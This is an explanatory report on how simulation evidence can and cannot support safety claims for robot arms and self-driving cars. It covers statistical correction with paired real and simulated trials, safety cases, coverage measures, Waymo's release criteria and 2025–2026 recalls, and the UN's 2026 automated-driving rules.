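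The experiments did not fully meet the assumption of random draws because the additional objects came from a different collection. Badithela and colleagues removed objects unlike the real ones and acknowledge that no suitable large collection exists. In the π0 test, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones. If the additional objects really were harder, the estimate would be about 5 points too low, and the confidence interval would not account for this error.

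*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related technique, control variates, to driving. It weights the simulated results by how closely they track the real ones, rather than applying the full correction. In the weak match above, a weight of about one half would reduce the standard error to 0.037, so even that simulator would help a little. But Badithela and colleagues warn that when there are few trials, such confidence intervals may contain the true average less often than claimed.

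*Sim2Val* paired recorded drives with simulated reconstructions and compared measurements such as the closest distance to another vehicle. The correlations between real and simulated measurements were above 0.9. At intersections, 138 real scenes combined with simulation gave as precise an estimate of that distance as 807 real scenes alone.

### Why the correction does not work for rare failures

Suppose a robot arm injures a person's hand once in 1,000 real runs, but the simulated hand always moves away in time. There is a 90% chance that 100 paired trials will contain no injury. In that case, every real result matches its simulated copy, so the correction is zero. The 2,000 additional simulations also contain no injuries, so the estimated injury rate is zero, and the formula above gives a standard error of zero.

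That precision is false. By the 3/r rule, 100 real trials without an injury show only that the rate is probably below 3%, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. SureSim's intervals remain valid with few trials, so they would not shrink to zero, but they would be too wide to be useful. To show that the simulator misses injuries in fewer than one run in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 pairs without a missed injury. Establishing the same bound by testing the arm without a simulator would take just as many real trials.

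Badithela and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. When they tested π0 only from its three easier starting positions, its average real score was 0.983. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and the differences between them varied twice as much as the real scores did, so simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

Failures are rare, so *Sim2Val* measures distance from other cars, which can be recorded on every drive. But a simulator that accurately predicts the average distance in ordinary traffic may still predict crashes poorly. For example, a policy might keep a normal distance from other cars but fail to recognize one coming the wrong way, and the simulator might not reproduce that failure.

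Testers can learn more by choosing dangerous scenes for the paired trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest running more real trials where simulation and reality seem to differ most. If testers record the probability of choosing each scene, they can correct for the selection by weighting the results, as in importance sampling. For the arm that lowers a pan, testers could compare the simulated contact with real contact on a dummy hand fitted with force sensors. This would check the simulated force but not the person's reaction.

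## What simulation can prove in a safety case

A developer deciding whether to release a policy has to combine its simulation results with everything else it knows about the system. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea predates self-driving cars, and *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) traces it to other industries, which often wrote such arguments only after a disaster.

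A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose the developer claims that its car handles wrong-way vehicles on motorways at least as well as an attentive human driver. That claim depends on several smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The tests include the wrong-way encounters that are likely to happen. | Police and road operators' records |
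| The simulator predicts what the real car would do. | Paired runs on a track at lower speeds |
| In simulation, the policy does at least as well as the reference driver. | Results from generated scenarios |
| The developer releases the same software that it tested. | Version records |

Generated scenarios directly support only the claim about performance in simulation. If the simulated sensors detect oncoming headlights earlier than real sensors would, even a million successful runs will not show that the policy reacts in time on the road.

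### What a failure or a pass shows

One failure can disprove a claim that a car always stops for a flooded lane, but disproving a claim about a rate, such as fewer than one crash in ten million miles, also requires knowing how often the situation occurs. A simulated failure may come from an error in the simulator, so it counts against the real system only after someone reproduces it physically, as Goel and colleagues did with their 3D-printed plugs, or traces it to a fault in the system's code. The developer then has to fix the policy, add a safeguard or make a narrower claim.

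A pass is weaker evidence because its value depends on coverage and on the simulator's accuracy. Let b be an upper bound on the simulated failure rate, s the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, and c the share of real operating conditions that the tests represent. In the worst case, the policy always fails in the conditions that the tests leave out, so:

real failure rate ≤ c × b/s + (1 − c)

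Suppose 3,000 randomly drawn scenarios produce no failures, so b is 0.1% by the 3/r rule. If the simulator reproduces 80% of real failures and the tests represent 99% of real conditions, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 1.12%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the 1% of conditions the tests don't represent. Running ten times as many scenarios without a failure would lower the bound only to 1.01%.

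Assuming that the policy always fails in untested conditions is pessimistic, but a developer needs evidence from outside the tests to assume anything better. Guidance from the University of York similarly describes simulation as useful for showing that a system copes with known triggers of failure but less suited to unknown ones. It concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

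### Waymo's published approach

Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Every trip carries some risk, so what counts as unreasonable depends on how much risk society accepts. To make the claim testable, Waymo sets acceptance criteria for different hazards and a measurable target for each.

Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to a cyclist, come from how it drives. In-service operational hazards, such as a malicious person getting into a car, come from running the service.

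They then describe behavioural tests by five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake
- whether the test concerns traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the driving system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the result concerns a single event or an average over many

This helps a developer find gaps in a test suite. The suite might contain thousands of cases in which a car that is working properly responds to another driver's mistake, but none in which a car with a frozen camera causes the conflict.

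Waymo also checks whether the argument and evidence are credible and whether its staff followed the process. It published the approach partly to answer the criticism that companies write safety cases to collect favourable evidence. The 2023 paper describes methods but does not include the safety case, so outsiders can criticize Waymo's reasoning but cannot check its results.

In a later paper, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release. Four of them show how predicted behaviour enters the decision:

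| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver such as NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and cars that someone has to retrieve |
| High-severity risk | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, performance in them, and how often new ones turn up |

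The predicted crash rate combines events from testing and past operation with counterfactual simulations of crashes and near misses. The criterion on impeded progress penalizes a car that avoids crashes by not moving.

Waymo grades collision-avoidance scenarios in groups. A scenario counts in the car's favour if the car does better than the reference driver, and against it if the car does worse. A group could therefore pass even if the car crashed in a few scenarios where the reference driver did not. The review of high-severity risk may catch such cases, but the passing scores are not public. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use.

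Waymo acknowledges that no single method covers all the risks, and that nobody can yet combine every source of risk into one number. The decision to release therefore involves judgement, which is reasonable for a complex system but makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. After release, Waymo compares its predictions with what happens on the road. Publishing the predicted and observed crash rates side by side would give outsiders a good test of its simulations.

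### What coverage can measure

Parameter coverage, one of several kinds of coverage, measures how much of a scenario's range of speeds, gaps and angles the tests include. As the earlier pedestrian and cyclist tests showed, an index that counts each parameter separately can reach 100% while most combinations remain untested.

Coverage of the operational design domain measures how many of the permitted roads and conditions the tests include. If a developer distinguishes four road types, five kinds of weather and three levels of light, there are 60 combinations. One run in each would count as full coverage, even though a combination such as "heavy rain on a fast road at night" could mean anything from a wet surface to half a metre of standing water.

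Hazard coverage measures how many of the hazards on a list the tests address. The list can include unlikely events that a table of weather and road types would miss, but it contains only what its writers thought of or found in records.

Even when tests cover the edges of a range well, a policy can still perform poorly in the middle. Li and colleagues found that some policies pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it.

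None of these measures counts hazards that nobody has imagined. Waymo tries to reduce that gap through what it calls discovery, and it tracks how often it finds new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A standard statistical formula, the Good–Turing estimate, shows what such a rate can reveal:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total events seen

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 hazardous events, and 12 kinds of event have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 0.12%. At 1,000 hazardous events a day, the fleet would encounter about one new kind each day.

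The formula requires events sampled from real use. When applied to a generator's output, it estimates only how soon the generator will produce something new. A generator that had stopped producing new kinds of events would have a discovery rate near zero, even if it had missed many hazards that exist on real roads. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new event could be a harmless mattress in the road or a collapsed bridge.

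### When the tests share the policy's blind spots

A policy trained on a generator's scenarios can pass that generator's tests by learning its quirks. If every simulated pedestrian pauses before stepping off the kerb, the policy may learn to brake when it sees the pause. Testing on held-out scenarios from the same generator would not expose this, because those pedestrians pause too. Liu and colleagues' policy crashed far less often after training on SCENGE's scenarios, but its test scenes also came from SCENGE. Reconstructed crashes or scenarios from an unrelated generator would be a better test.

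Repeated testing on the same scenarios causes a similar problem even if the policy never trains on them. Suppose a policy fails 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, and engineers patch those 20 cases. The policy then passes all 1,000, which seems to show that its failure rate is below 0.3%. If each patch works only for the case that prompted it, the true rate is still about 2%, and the policy will fail about 20 of the next 1,000 scenarios. The developer needs a fresh sample of scenarios for the final estimate.

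The generator and the policy may also be built on similar foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to particular tasks. In DeepMind's robot study, one Gemini model controlled the robot, another edited the photographs, and a third checked the hazardous scenes. If the training data for all three contained few glass doors, the image model might rarely add one, the checking model might not recognize the danger, and the robot might push a trolley into a glass door.

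Testing can miss many more failures when the policy and the scenario generator have trouble with the same hazards. Suppose that out of 1,000 kinds of hazard, a policy mishandles 50 and the generator never produces 100 of them. If the two groups are unrelated, about 5 of the 50 failures will be among the hazards the generator misses, so testing can find the other 45 or so. If shared weaknesses raise the overlap to 40, testing can find only 10. The policy would then look much safer, although it mishandles just as many hazards.

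The size of the overlap between real models would have to be measured. DeepMind's re-creation of some scenes with physical props was a useful independent check, but it could not reveal hazards that the models never generated. Crash reports, injury records and suggestions from people who do the job can supply some of these missing hazards. For example, a warehouse worker may know that colleagues reach under a moving arm to free a jammed box, even if no model generates that scenario.

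### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, both of which require manufacturers to make a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognize one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how to put it into its own law.

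Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within the six months allowed by the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

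The rules have four main parts:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the driving system.
- **Safety case.** It has to show, with claims, arguments and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Credible tests.** It has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible.
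- **In-service monitoring.** After release, it has to monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events to the authorities.

This approach differs from UN Regulation 157 and its simulated reference driver. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. That suits systems whose most dangerous situations nobody can list in advance, but it leaves much more to the assessor's judgment.

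#### What a manufacturer has to show about its tests

Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant parts of the regulation in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must also explain how it chose the scenarios, how it measured coverage of the operational design domain, and what target it set. The assessor then considers whether the simulations, track tests and road tests together provide enough coverage.

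Driving on real roads is one of the three kinds of test the regulation requires, so miles driven are evidence, though not enough on their own. Foretellix goes too far in concluding that they are not evidence. It is right that the quoted text demands more than a count of simulations, but "reasonable coverage" still allows a weak measure. A manufacturer could choose the index that counts each parameter separately, and it would be up to the assessor to object.

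A proposed amendment to the global template, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a simulator like OmniDreams, those limitations should include the 533-millisecond wait between plans and the missing brake lights on the map. An assessor could then reject the simulator as evidence that a policy reacts quickly but accept it for testing whether the policy chooses the right lane.

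The EU's existing rules for approving automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already include criteria for judging virtual test results. But much of the detail is still unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries may adopt the guidance on the new rules in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. Wider UN discussions about replacing physical tests with virtual ones have yet to settle credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

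Authorities can also run their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims. A proposed explanation of the regulation would allow these tests to be virtual, inside or outside the operational design domain, as long as they stay within the simulator's capabilities. Using the manufacturer's simulator can help an authority catch selective reporting, but any errors in the physics or sensor models will also affect the authority's results.

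### Standards for robot arms

The UN rules cover only road vehicles. The main international standard for industrial robot arms is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools and surroundings. The standard is built around risk assessment and protective measures, such as guards, emergency stops and limits on speed or force. The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance for work close to people on how much contact force and pressure different parts of the body can tolerate. Unlike the UN rules, the standard is not organized around a safety case with coverage targets for a learned policy.

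A separate safety controller can reduce how much engineers have to prove through simulation. Suppose the controller reliably stops the arm whenever a person comes within reach. The claim that the arm will not strike that person then depends mainly on the controller and its sensors, and the vision-language-action model can choose a bad movement without causing an injury. Engineers can test a simple controller far more thoroughly than a large neural network.

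A force limit can prevent bruises, but not burns from a hot pan or cuts from a knife. Stopping near people does not protect a laptop with scissors on its keyboard. ISO 10218 is written for industrial robots, so a kitchen robot that chooses its own movements around children also needs a broader safety argument.

### What Waymo's recalls show

Waymo has one of the most developed published approaches to driving safety, but it has still had to recall its software for faults that appeared on public roads. In such a recall, the company changes the software or restricts its use without having to bring the cars back to a workshop.

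On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. Its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) said the final remedy was still being developed.

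Another recall concerned motorway construction zones. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended or restricted motorway driving, updated the software and began resuming motorway service on 25 June.

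Waymo had shown a simulated flooded street when it announced its world model in February. It is tempting to conclude that the simulations failed, but neither filing describes what Waymo had simulated before the events. Several histories would fit the flood case:

| What may have happened before release | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Waymo never tested a flooded fast road. | The tests lacked coverage. |
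| It tested only shallow water, where driving on was acceptable. | The parameter range was too narrow. |
| The simulated car stopped, but the real one did not. | The simulator was inaccurate. |
| The simulated car drove in, and Waymo released the software anyway. | The acceptance criterion or the decision was wrong. |

The faults behind these recalls reached public roads despite Waymo's whole process, including simulation. The recalls do not show how many other faults simulation caught, or whether Waymo would have had fewer recalls without it.

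They also show why generating a convincing flood is only part of a test. The car had already detected the water but failed to respond correctly, so a useful test would have to specify when the car should stop. At 40 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop. The tester should vary the water's depth and the distance at which it becomes visible, using distances both shorter and longer than 49 metres. The simulator also needs to model how the car loses control in deep water, which a video of a flooded street does not do.

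The temporary remedy meant that Waymo had to show that its cars would stay away from flooded fast roads, rather than that they could handle them. Keeping them away depends on weather data, maps and how quickly Waymo can restrict the service, so simulating the car's driving would provide only part of the evidence.

An earlier recall shows how a software update can make old test results unreliable. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The fault came from the interaction between the new prediction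 software and the unchanged feature, so retesting only the prediction software might have missed it.

### Combining simulation with evidence from the road

Waymo's road record is strong despite these recalls. Its published rates through June 2026 imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse. The upper end of the 95% range is almost 9 crashes, which is still only about 15% of the number expected from human drivers.

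A car with such a record can still behave dangerously in a specific situation. The 13 construction-zone events in the filing might not have changed the rate of serious crashes, because a car can drive through a closed lane without hitting anyone. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where those events took place. A car can therefore be recalled for a dangerous fault and still be safer than human drivers overall.

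A staged release, in which a developer first puts new software on a few cars, can limit the number of people exposed to such a fault. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 miles and each car drives 150 miles a day. With 50 cars, it should appear about once every 13 days. With 3,800 cars, it should appear almost six times a day. The smaller fleet gives the developer time to notice the first event before there are dozens. But 50 cars would need more than three years, on average, to encounter a fault that appears once in ten million miles.

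The school-bus fault shows that even a gradual release can miss a more common problem. The new software was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. Field monitoring then found the problem, and by 17 November every affected car had the corrected software.

Simulation can help most after a real event reveals a hazard that the scenario generator may never have produced. Testers can generate hundreds of variants of the event, with different buses, road widths and traffic, and check that a fix works in all of them before it reaches the fleet. The fleet would take months to encounter the same situations on the road. Crash records from human drivers add hazards that the fleet has not yet encountered, though they cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

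An operator of robot arms could collect evidence in the same way. The arm could first work behind a barrier, handling cold, empty pans, while sensors record every time someone reaches over. These records would show how often hands enter the workspace, how fast they move and whether people pull back. The operator could use them to build more realistic simulations and to check the safety controller before removing the barrier.
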